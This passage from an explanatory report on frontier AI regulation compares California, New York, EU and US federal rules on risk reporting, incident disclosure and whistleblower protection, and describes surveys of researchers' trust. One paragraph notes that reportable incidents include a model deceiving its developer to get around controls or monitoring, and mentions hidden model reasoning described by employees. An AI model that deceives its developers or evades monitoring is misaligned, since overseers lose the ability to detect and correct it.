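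| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to reduce serious risks | Safety frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | Mostly not |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing | Early access to some models | Not unless the developer plans to release them |

California places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. At least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

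If the meter company were this large and its model could cause a blackout on that scale, it would have to send the state its risk assessment even if it never released the model. Householders would not see the summary. If the company had found the faults with a smaller model, it probably would not have to report anything.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), these include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Some of the hidden reasoning that employees described to Mills might qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

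The state can share incident reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary each year. Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. This lets an official, but not the public, check later whether a company used safety as a pretext.

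New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new duty to send regulators summaries of risks from internal use. New York's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states' laws may face a federal challenge, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at countering state regulation of AI.

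The EU rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of computing power, which may be well before release. Developers that sign the code of practice also promise to assess risks during development. But the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could keep a powerful model for its own research and tell European officials fairly little about what it found.

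The US government relies on developers to cooperate. Under the June 2026 order, developers can let officials examine a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Roll Call (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Models qualify through a classified test, and Tom's Hardware points out that developers don't need a licence or official approval to release them.

A federal testing centre had nevertheless completed more than 40 assessments by the spring, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so testers could look for dangerous abilities.

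On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for companies to examine their internal work, which the June order largely does not cover, but the accord is voluntary.

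A week later Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards had to cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. California and New York have gone furthest towards this, but under their laws the information goes to officials rather than to the outside scientists Kokotajlo wanted to involve. None of these laws clearly required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found.

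### Protection for whistleblowers

An official who doesn't know that a result exists can't ask to see it, so disclosure laws depend partly on employees who are willing to speak up. Some have had to risk a lot of money to do so. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. OpenAI dropped the condition that May, after journalists revealed it.

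SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report that their company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each employee who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.

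These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happened to see an alarming result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also don't cover someone who goes straight to a newspaper. New York relies mostly on its general employment law.

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission runs a confidential reporting service. Workers can sometimes go public and keep this protection, for example if there is an imminent danger to the public. This option is valuable when a company is hiding evidence of harm. A worker who knows a dangerous method should normally go to an official instead, because a newspaper story could spread the method.

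Schuett and colleagues suggest that a review board could also receive reports from whistleblowers, since its members may already be allowed to see confidential research. Employees would have to trust the board, though, and they might not if managers can dissolve it.

### What AI researchers think of outside review

In the 2019 survey that found 59% support for reviewing risky work before publication, Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers whom they trusted to shape advanced AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56.

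OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies. But most respondents answered before OpenAI sold any product or Google introduced stricter rules on publishing, so researchers may feel differently now.

No newer survey seems to have asked a large group of researchers the same questions about publication. Schuett also led a smaller survey in 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which received 51 responses from experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. About 98% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deploying a model and let outsiders audit it. This suggests strong support for outside review of models, at least among specialists, but it doesn't show whether they would want a committee to approve research papers.

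The bodies that researchers trusted most in 2019 still have little authority over what AI companies withhold. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, helps choose which models the US government should examine.
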